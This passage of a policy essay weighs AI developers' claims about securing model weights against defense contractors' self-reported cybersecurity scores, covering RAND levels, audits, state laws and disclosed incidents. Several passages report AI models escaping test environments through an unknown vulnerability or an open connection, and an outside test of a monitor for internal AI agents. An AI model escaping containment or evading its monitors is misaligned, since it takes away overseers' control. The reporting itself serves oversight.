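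DoD also missed many of the requirements, even though it has far more money and security staff than a machine shop and had no contract to win. That makes it harder to treat every unmet requirement at a contractor as a sign of carelessness or fraud. Some requirements may be difficult to meet on old equipment, or may do too little good to justify the cost.

Unlike with self-attestation, a senior official is supposed to review a DoD system's remaining weaknesses and decide whether to accept the risk before the system connects to the network. Although 7 percent of the CUI systems had no valid authorization, someone responsible for the data usually knows about the gaps. If a contractor posts a score of 110 when the correct score is 40, no official can decide whether to accept the risk of the contractor's unmet requirements.

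## What AI developers say about their own security, and who checks

AI developers describe their security in policies and risk reports, mostly against standards they wrote themselves, and post nothing like the SPRS score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one of the more detailed accounts. The company claims to protect its model weights against most criminals and corporate spies, but no outside test of that claim appears to be public. It admits that it cannot yet stop a foreign intelligence service that targets it.

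### What a thief would get

A leading model costs a great deal to train, but the result is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. The developer cannot cut off a thief's access, watch for misuse or filter out requests for help with a biological weapon, and the thief can retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

Ordinary customers send text to the developer's computers and get text back, without ever holding the model's weights. A rival can train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation, but developers are making that harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company report of the same name, relays Anthropic's view that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as other ways of copying a model's abilities become harder.

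The large size of model weights helps defenders because it makes them slower to steal. Anthropic says its weights run to several terabytes. Copying two terabytes (16 trillion bits) over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, and its security staff have that long to notice.

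### Five levels, defined by the attacker

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, set out five security levels in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Each level names the strongest attacker its protections should withstand. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

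| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
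| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 professionals, several years, up to $1 billion |

Unlike a contractor's score, which reflects the safeguards it has, a RAND level describes what would happen if someone attacked. That is closer to what a government or customer wants to know, but much harder to check. An inspector could confirm that a company has the safeguards RAND recommends for a given level, but to find out whether they work, the company would have to let a skilled team try to steal the weights. Even if that team failed, another team of the same size might succeed.

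The top level of security, protection against state-level attackers, may be out of reach for now. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment that such protection is "currently not possible", according to an unofficial copy of its announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out requirements for data centers meant to resist these attackers.

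### Anthropic's claim and its exclusions

Anthropic measures itself against its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL). Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the third level, ASL-3, had taken effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 covers both protection of the model weights and safeguards against misuse by customers. It is different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

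The clearest difference concerns insiders, whom RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic said that ASL-3 aims to protect weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, political hackers and corporate spies. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". A footnote defines these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, an engineer with ordinary computer skills and the right permissions counts as sophisticated. The exclusion therefore covers many of the employees best placed to steal a model.

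Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's page of policy updates. That day, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, and later that month it announced that ASL-3 was in force. Anthropic published the change, so a careful reader could know what the new claim covered, but someone who remembered ASL-3 only from the older policy would have thought it covered more than it did.

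The word "most" also makes the claim hard to refute, because Anthropic could still be well protected against most criminal gangs even if one stole the weights.

The February report lists ten safeguards as evidence. Two employees must agree before anyone gets access to the weights. Laptops run only approved software, and staff log in with hardware keys that don't work on fake login pages. Privileged users of cloud systems must log in again every hour. A stolen login should not work from outside approved networks, and limits on outgoing traffic slow the copying of large files. Other measures restrict which devices can connect, where staff can store weights, and how far an intruder can move between systems. The last is central monitoring for unusual activity.

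These are sensible measures against the attackers in scope, and some are stricter than what DoD asks of contractors. But the list does not show how completely Anthropic applies them, and auditors often found contractors using a safeguard on only some of their machines.

The unredacted report apparently says more about such gaps. In the public February list, only the two-person rule carries a note that Anthropic removed something. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company had redacted caveats on six of the ten safeguards, but does not identify the six. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses since February, or described them more fully to its staff. Publishing the caveats could help an attacker, but without them an outsider cannot tell whether the exceptions are minor or serious.

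Anthropic says it has "attempted to broadly align" its security program with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two common frameworks that companies can hire auditors to assess them against. This is a weaker claim than being certified. Even certification would not show how well the company protects its model weights, because neither framework includes a specific test of whether someone could steal them.

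### Work that was still under way

Other statements show that the security program was still incomplete. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to remove standing, high-privilege access to its weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in April 2026, nearly a year after ASL-3 took effect, because exposure was growing faster than defenses. The push reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

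Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Giving up that much product work makes its stated concern more believable. The move also suggests that a company can meet its own standard and still have a lot of important security work left. It does not show that Anthropic had fallen short of ASL-3, which never included a commitment that no one would have standing access.

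In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic set a further target of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The public version leaves out some material to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic grades its own progress and changes the goals as it goes. It disclosed that it had moved the deadline for a project on extremely secure research environments from May to September 2026. It then reported that it had broadly met the goal with a prototype, but disclosed that the prototype lacked matching physical security.

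In its roadmap, Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It is therefore promising effort rather than the kind of results that RAND's levels describe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends more for the industry than the company promises for itself. It says developers would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 once models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or fully automate the work of top research teams. For the biological weapons case, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. It argues that it cannot commit to the higher standard alone, because a company that paused while rivals went ahead might leave the world less safe. The policy's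 mention of SL4 is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has reached that level or promised to.

### Four other developers

The other leading developers also wrote down security standards in 2025: Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, xAI in its Risk Management Framework and Meta in its Frontier AI Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording in this table may no longer be in force.

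| Developer and year | What it said about security | Attackers covered | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | ASL-3 is in place | Most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders | Level reached |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Protections will stay at least as strong | The same | Commitment |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Most of a list of improvements by July 2027 | Not specified | Target |
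| Anthropic, 2026 | Roughly SL4 across the industry for more dangerous models | Well-resourced groups, potentially including states | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do | As in RAND's levels | Recommendation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its own "High" security standard for models with "High" capability | No RAND level named | Commitment |
| xAI, 2025 | Security sufficient to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor | Non-state attackers | Level reached |
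| Meta, 2025 | Strict limits on access to models that reach a high-risk threshold | No RAND level named | Commitment |

Only the first and seventh rows contain claims that a company's defenses already stop a particular kind of attacker. xAI's claim was at least as strong as Anthropic's, since it did not qualify "non-state actor" with "most", but xAI's framework gave much less supporting detail. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as having High capability in biology. OpenAI's own rules required its security to be good enough by then, so the release turned its commitment into an implied claim that it was.

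Meta is a special case because it has published the weights of many of its models. Nobody needs to steal those, so security levels matter only for the weights it keeps private.

### Outside reviewers and what they looked at

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, but requires it only when a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. In October the company still said such automation might arrive in early 2027, so the requirement had apparently not yet applied.

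Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also ask for a review. The blogger Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

A required review would be fairly independent. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve them, and they see a nearly unredacted version of the report. However, they need expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities but don't need any in breaking into networks, and they judge the report's reasoning. They could find that the argument for ASL-3 is weak, or that Anthropic should have published more of the six caveats, but they might not learn whether the two-person rule works on every system. A separate third-party review, roughly once a year, checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

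The evaluator METR has shown that outside review can produce unwelcome findings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That review did not cover the security appendix. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August. The test was on a real system, but it concerned agents evading supervision, not outsiders stealing weights.

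Other critics have had to argue from public facts. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, starts from the premise that model weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic promises in its standard to protect against corporate espionage teams. The post argues that these must include teams at the hosting companies. It concludes that Anthropic probably could not stop those teams and is therefore probably breaking its own policy.

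The premise is correct, since Anthropic sells its main models through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all also develop AI. The conclusion depends on who counts as an insider. If cloud employees with access to the machines are sophisticated insiders, the May 2025 change means the standard no longer covers them. Anthropic would then be keeping its promise, but the promise would not cover some of the people best placed to breach its security. The wording allows either reading, so an outsider cannot tell which is right.

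### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection or provide for anyone to test it. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. These duties apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue, so the penalty for a violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. By comparison, LOGZONE paid 74 percent of what it had received under two contracts.

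New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach and does not require a security audit either. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits may reveal little about security if auditors only check whether a company follows its published framework, since a company that follows a weak framework could still pass.

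The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to naming the attackers their security is meant to stop. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information and evaluate models. A company that responds with incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a much larger deterrent than the American fines, but the Commission must first request the relevant information, and the code does not establish routine break-in tests.

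RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards and named verification as one of four elements a compliance regime needs. Until the Illinois audits begin, American state law will rely mostly on disclosure and penalties.

Congress has also directed DoD, in section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys and, where feasible, to build on existing programs such as CMMC. The framework is meant to be applied through procurement rules, so it would bind only companies that sell to DoD. In July, DoD suspended third-party certification, the part of CMMC that would have given such a framework an outside check.

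### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed limited access. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents got in through third-party software.

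The researchers reached information including meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal Slack messages, according to AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

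The intrusion does not contradict ASL-3. That standard protects model weights, and one of its ten safeguards separates sensitive systems from less sensitive ones because an intruder may get into the less sensitive ones. The intrusion is also only weak evidence in Anthropic's favor. Nothing public shows that Cathedral tried to move from the business systems toward the weights, so the separation may not have been tested. The account of what the agents did not reach also comes from Anthropic itself.

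But Cathedral is a small, non-state group, the kind of attacker ASL-3 is supposed to stop, and it got inside quickly. A criminal with the same access could have used the messages to learn who has access to the weights and then sent those employees convincing emails. As in the objection about cloud hosts, Anthropic's security depended on another company's product.

### Incidents inside the safeguards

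Some of the most useful evidence comes from failures that Anthropic itself disclosed. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The key let people use the models but not copy them, so the incident is evidence about access controls, not about the protection of model weights.

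A longer failure involved the half of ASL-3 that covers misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from people hired to give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and that outside vendors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

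This case most resembles the contractors' wrong scores. For eleven months Anthropic said publicly that it had ASL-3 safeguards, while one of the most important was missing from 133 million exchanges. Nobody has shown that the company knew. It found the gap and published it, which is better than what MORSECORP did after its consultant's report. But a company can sincerely report a safeguard that isn't running everywhere, and its own monitoring may miss the error if the failure also disables the logs.

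Anthropic also reported in July that Claude models had reached real computer systems during three security evaluations because a testing partner had left internet access open. The company said its internal security was not a factor. The office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The delay is a reason to doubt that Anthropic would promptly notice every kind of intrusion, though it is weak evidence about whether a thief could copy the weights.

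OpenAI's failure was more serious in one respect. According to Anthropic, OpenAI reported that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment, whereas Claude had only found an open connection. Both cases concern AI systems getting out, but they matter to weight security because a model that can find such flaws in its own developer's defenses could also help an outsider find them.

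Earlier cases at other developers involved people who had been given access. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. Because Meta had handed out the copies, the leak is little evidence about the security of its network. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while still working there. The charges concerned an employee with legitimate access, though not to weights. Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 would not cover theft by an employee with similar access to its weights.

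## How far the contractor record bears on AI developers' claims

A reader who distrusts AI developers' security claims because of what happened with defense contractors is arguing by analogy. The argument has four premises:

1. The company gains if others believe its security is good.
2. Outsiders cannot see the systems that the company describes.
3. Hardly anyone checks.
4. Claims that contractors made under those conditions were unreliable.

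The conclusion is that developers' claims are probably unreliable too. It also depends on an unstated assumption that the first three conditions made the contractors' claims unreliable. If the cause was instead something specific to contractors, such as small firms' ignorance of the standard, the conclusion does not follow.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits developers at least as well as it fits contractors, who gained little from a high score until CMMC set a minimum. Some developers' own policies require a certain level of security before they release a model, so admitting that they haven't reached it could delay a product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

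But AI developers, unlike contractors, write their own security standards. LOGZONE could not delete requirements from NIST SP 800-171, but Anthropic was able to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3, and did so in the same month it announced that ASL-3 was in force. The pressure that may have led some contractors to post wrong scores could instead lead developers to weaken their standards, so that their claims would be true but mean less than people assume.

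The second premise holds. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release, but they tested the models and not the networks that hold the weights. Outsiders also make their own estimates of security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post, puts the leading companies at roughly RAND's SL3. Since that is higher than Anthropic claims for itself, the estimate was probably made without seeing much of Anthropic's network.

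The third premise is true for now, since no outside test of a developer's weight security appears to be public. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. An auditor hired to monitor model safety might also never examine how the company protects its weights.

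The fourth premise needs the most qualification. Many contractors' scores were far too high, but even DIBCAC's group of 16 had admitted to large gaps. Brundage and colleagues support the premise with cases from other industries, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they blame partly on excessive self-certification. But people remember the Boeing case because it ended in disaster, so, like the fraud settlements, it can't show how often self-certification fails.

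### Which causes carry over

The reasons for the contractors' errors are a better guide to AI developers' claims than the number of errors. A developer that wrote its own standard should rarely misread it. It is more likely to mistake a policy for a working measure, and Anthropic's missing biological weapons filters were a similar error.

Developers can also draw boundaries too narrowly. Brundage and colleagues describe a company that protects its public service well but leaves its training systems and stored weights more exposed. They also warn against judging a company by its best-known model, because the company may run research versions and internal tools with wider permissions. An accurate account of the public product would then mislead people, as Georgia Tech's campus plan allegedly did.

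Outdated claims could be a bigger problem for AI developers than for contractors. A contractor that makes brackets may run much the same network for years, while an AI developer keeps adding models, tools and computing clusters. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks, so even an honest security claim in an annual report could be wrong for most of the year.

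### How much a claim tells us

Suppose 100 companies all have a reason to claim that they meet a standard, and the 25 that do meet it all say so. If 80 percent of the other 75 also say so, there are 60 false claims and 25 true ones, and a company making the claim has a 25/85, or 29 percent, chance of complying. An outsider who already put the chance at 25 percent has learned almost nothing. If only 20 percent of the others make the claim, there are 15 false claims, and the chance rises to 25/40, or 63 percent.

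In general, if a share *c* of companies comply and a share *f* of the rest claim to, the probability that a company making the claim complies is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

| Share that comply (*c*) | Share of the rest that claim to (*f*) | Probability of compliance, given a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 29% |
| 25% | 20% | 63% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% |
| 80% | 20% | 95% |

The figure of a quarter is an illustration borrowed from DIBCAC's results, not an estimate for AI developers. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of developers meet their own standards, and there are so few developers that a share is not very meaningful anyway. The lower half of the table shows that someone who starts out thinking most developers comply will still think so after hearing their claims. But at a false-claim rate of 80 percent, that confidence comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

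A company's claim to comply multiplies the odds that it does by 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of noncompliant companies that would make the same claim. This factor is 1.25 when *f* is 80 percent and 5 when it is 20 percent, so a claim is stronger evidence when fewer of the companies that fall short would make it.

A rough estimate of *f* is possible for contractors. In CyberSheath's 2025 survey, 69 percent said, based on a self-assessment, that they complied with DoD's rules. If 25 percent actually complied, and all of them said so, then 44 of every 75 noncompliant companies (59 percent) also claimed to comply. Knowing that a company claimed to comply would then raise the probability that it did from 25 to 36 percent. This calculation combines two groups of companies chosen in different ways and two definitions of compliance, so it can only suggest that contractors' claims were weak evidence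 of compliance.

Vague wording raises *f* for developers. A company with mediocre security can sincerely claim to stop "most" criminals, but it would hesitate to claim that two people must approve every access to its weights on every system, because an employee could show that claim to be false.

Admissions of weakness deserve more trust than claims of strength. In the example, every compliant company makes the claim, so a company that doesn't make it must fall short. Real companies are less predictable, but Anthropic has little to gain by saying that it cannot stop a foreign intelligence service, so that statement is more credible than its claim about criminals. Still, the admission does Anthropic little harm, since RAND has said that nobody can yet stop the most capable states.

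The same arithmetic shows what an outside check could add. In the case with 85 claims, suppose an auditor passes all 25 compliant companies and wrongly passes one in ten of the other 60. Of the 31 companies that pass, 81 percent comply. But auditors chosen and paid by industrial plants in Gujarat missed about 88 percent of violations. An auditor that lenient would pass about 53 of the 60 noncompliant companies, and only 32 percent of the companies that passed would comply.

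### Reasons to trust developers more, and less

A leading AI developer is best compared to a large defense contractor, not a small one like LOGZONE, because it can afford a big security staff. DIBCAC found strong security programs at the first large companies it visited. But money doesn't guarantee compliance. DoD's own systems met only 78 percent of the requirements for contractors, and Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI companies that have had research secrets stolen.

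Developers also own what they are protecting. When a contractor loses a submarine design, most of the harm falls on the Navy, whereas a developer that loses its model weights loses an asset it spent heavily to create. This is a good reason to expect developers to work harder on security than contractors did, but a weaker reason to believe their reports, because a company can want good security and still overstate it. The developer also bears only part of the harm if the thief uses the model to attack other people.

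AI developers get far more scrutiny than defense contractors do. LOGZONE's perfect score went unchallenged for nearly 28 months in a database the public can't see. Bloggers, researchers and legislators read Anthropic's risk reports closely and notice changes in wording. But they are mostly reading documents, and careful reading would not have revealed that the filters were off.

Unlike defense contractors, AI developers have no agreed method for scoring their security. DIBCAC could show that LOGZONE's score of 110 should have been −170 because both scores were calculated under the same rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, says that AI has "no common measuring stick", whereas nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards.

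The same proposal cites the defense industry as a better example because staff of the Defense Contract Management Agency work inside contractors' plants and oversee production. That industry may be a better example for weapons production, but the agency's cybersecurity assessment center, DIBCAC, assessed only 220 companies in three years. DoD mostly took contractors' word for the security of the networks that held the weapons' designs, much as outsiders now take AI developers' word for their security.

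Some of the most important claims are also the hardest to test, because they concern state attackers, who have the most resources and may leave the fewest traces. A developer can't recall a stolen model, just as the Navy couldn't recall its stolen undersea warfare data. But a thief with enough computing power can run a stolen model at once, while a country that steals a missile design still has to build the missile. Better models soon overtake a stolen one, which limits the damage somewhat. Even so, a 63 percent chance that a security claim is true might be acceptable for a supplier of brackets but far too low for the developer of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

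### What each remedy would have caught

The three contractors that settled fraud allegations offer a rough test of the proposed remedies. The table combines what happened with a judgment of what probably would have happened had the remedies been in place. Georgia Tech denied the allegations against it.

| Remedy | LOGZONE | MORSECORP | Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Probably, since its security plan was enough to lower the score | Possibly, depending on what the plan showed | Probably not, since the campus plan looked sound |
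| Liability and whistleblowers | No insider came forward | Yes, after two years | Yes, after 19 months |
| An auditor the company pays | Probably | Yes, but the company kept the result to itself | Only if the auditor asked which computers the plan covered |
| A government assessor | Yes, after nearly 28 months | Probably | Probably, if the assessor inspected the labs |
| Adversarial testing | Probably, though without producing a score | Probably, for the technical gaps | Possibly, through a laptop outside the lab's plan |

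Publishing more evidence is the easiest remedy, and developers could do it without much risk. Anthropic lists ten safeguards but has redacted caveats about six of them. It could publish the share of relevant systems that each safeguard covers without saying which systems are exposed. Readers would still depend on Anthropic's count, but an employee or auditor could more easily contradict a precise number.

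Whistleblowers exposed two of the three contractors, and they can reveal what a company has hidden from its auditors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills on frontier AI, finds that whistleblower protections are common and that nearly all the frameworks require security measures such as protecting model weights. But protection from retaliation is a weaker incentive than a reward, which the False Claims Act offers only for exposing fraud against the government. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to AI whistleblowers, though mainly for the most demanding audits.

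Liability also depends on someone defining the offense. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would count unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident, according to a summary by the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). A duty to report thefts reveals a false security claim only after a thief has exploited the weakness, and perhaps not even then if the company fails to notice. Contractors often couldn't tell DoD whether an attack on them had succeeded.

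### Four depths of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check both a developer's specific claims and its practices as a whole, including information security. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the findings. These differ from RAND's security levels, since an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's security is poor.

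| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
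| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The authors call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible.

AAL-1 would be too weak to support a claim about the security of a model's weights. At that level, auditors mostly send requests to one AI system and accept most of what the company says without checking it. This would teach them a lot about how the model responds to users but very little about who could copy it. Like a Medium Assessment of a contractor, such an audit might catch documents as poor as LOGZONE's seem to have been, but not a plan as polished as Georgia Tech's.

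AAL-2 is closer to DIBCAC's High Assessment. Its auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, interview staff in several departments, and should be able to find basic failures of security measures in the areas they examine. They might have found Anthropic's missing filters, but only if they had thought to look at traffic from the people the company hired to give feedback.

Several of the proposal's co-authors work for METR and other organizations that assess AI companies, and so could benefit if audits became standard. But they acknowledge that audits can miss problems, citing Enron and Wirecard as cases where financial auditors failed because much of their income came from a few large clients.

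### Who pays the auditor

AI auditors would face the same danger, since there are only a few large developers to work for. Anthropic's draft bill would not remove that danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but developers could still pay them if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results".

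Brundage and colleagues support that condition but call it insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring more work. They want alternatives to direct payment, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. Either approach could include assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat trial.

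An auditor's findings have to reach someone outside the company, no matter who pays for the audit. MORSECORP's consultant found problems, but the company left its old score in DoD's database. If the contract had required the consultant to send its findings to a regulator at the same time as the company, the government would have learned of the problems then.

### Government assessors

Members of Congress disagree about whether the government should do the checking itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations.

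Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That is inaccurate, because defense contractors largely did police their own cybersecurity, but their record supports the argument that industries should not police themselves.

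DIBCAC's results suggest that government assessments are of higher quality. Its assessors do not need a contractor's business, and they lowered scores drastically when they thought the evidence called for it. But they could visit very few of the roughly 80,000 companies. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so one small team could visit them all. Brundage and colleagues object that governments have trouble hiring enough people with the right skills and keeping up with the technology. They would leave most auditing to private firms under public oversight. But their objection applies more to judging a new model's abilities than to checking who can log in to a server.

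Timing is a bigger problem for the SAFE AI Act, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues also describe evaluators who test models, and they might not notice that the weights are poorly protected. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow and that audits must be mandatory, but they too were asking for audits of models. Unless lawmakers explicitly include weight security, companies could satisfy an audit requirement without anyone checking how well the weights are protected.

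### Trying to steal the weights

Adversarial testing, in which a hired team attacks the system, comes closest to showing whether a system meets one of RAND's levels. Brundage and colleagues favor it over checklists because testers can combine several small weaknesses that would each look harmless on a list. It would also help with the boundary problem, since attackers can target computers that a company left out of its plan.

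An SL3 attack, as Nevo and colleagues define it, takes ten professionals several months, so a company shows little about SL3 if two testers fail in two weeks. A full-scale test would cost about as much as an AAL-2 audit. Matching an SL4 or SL5 attack would cost far more, so nobody is likely to test the highest levels in full. Testers can save time by starting with an ordinary employee's login, as if an earlier stage of the attack had already worked, but then they test only part of the defense.

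One failed attempt is also weak evidence that security is good. If a gang of a given strength would succeed one time in three, a single realistic test would miss the problem two times in three. A successful attempt is much stronger evidence, because it disproves the claim. Developers should therefore expect such tests to expose bad security more often than they confirm good security.

### Objections to outside checks

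DoD gave cost as a reason for suspending certification, but checking AI developers would cost much less. About 26,700 contractor assessments a year would cost roughly $830 million at DoD's estimate of $31,000 for a small company's assessor. AAL-2 audits of the six companies in the White House agreement would cost about $6 million at the low end of the estimate. Cost is a stronger objection if audits stay voluntary because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, careful companies would then pay for audits that careless rivals skip.

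A shortage of qualified auditors is also more manageable than it was for contractors. Few people understand both AI and security, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they would be judging. Brundage and colleagues would not let a lead auditor hold shares in the audited company, which leaves even fewer candidates. But much of the checking of how well model weights are protected is conventional, and an industry of penetration testers already does it. A few dozen of them might be enough for the leading developers.

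Developers can fairly object that a detailed security report would help attackers. To limit that risk, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, give different parts of the work to different people, and publish only a summary. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full version. Because the public would have to trust the summary, Brundage and colleagues want it to state what the auditors examined, what they could not see, and how confident they are.

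Attackers could also get in through the auditors. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a task force that the British defense think tank set up to study this risk, with members from AI companies, evaluators and the security industry. The concern is reasonable, since people at outside contractors got unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. Cryptographic protections that would let an auditor test a model without being able to take it are still immature. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used only small systems not in production.

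But auditors can check how well model weights are protected without having access to them. They can watch an employee try to copy a file without the required second approval, read the access logs on a company screen, and leave their notes in the building. Their knowledge of the defenses would still be valuable to a spy, so companies have good reason to vet them and keep the team small. A few supervised visitors would add little to the risk a developer already accepts from its own privileged staff and the cloud companies that host its models.
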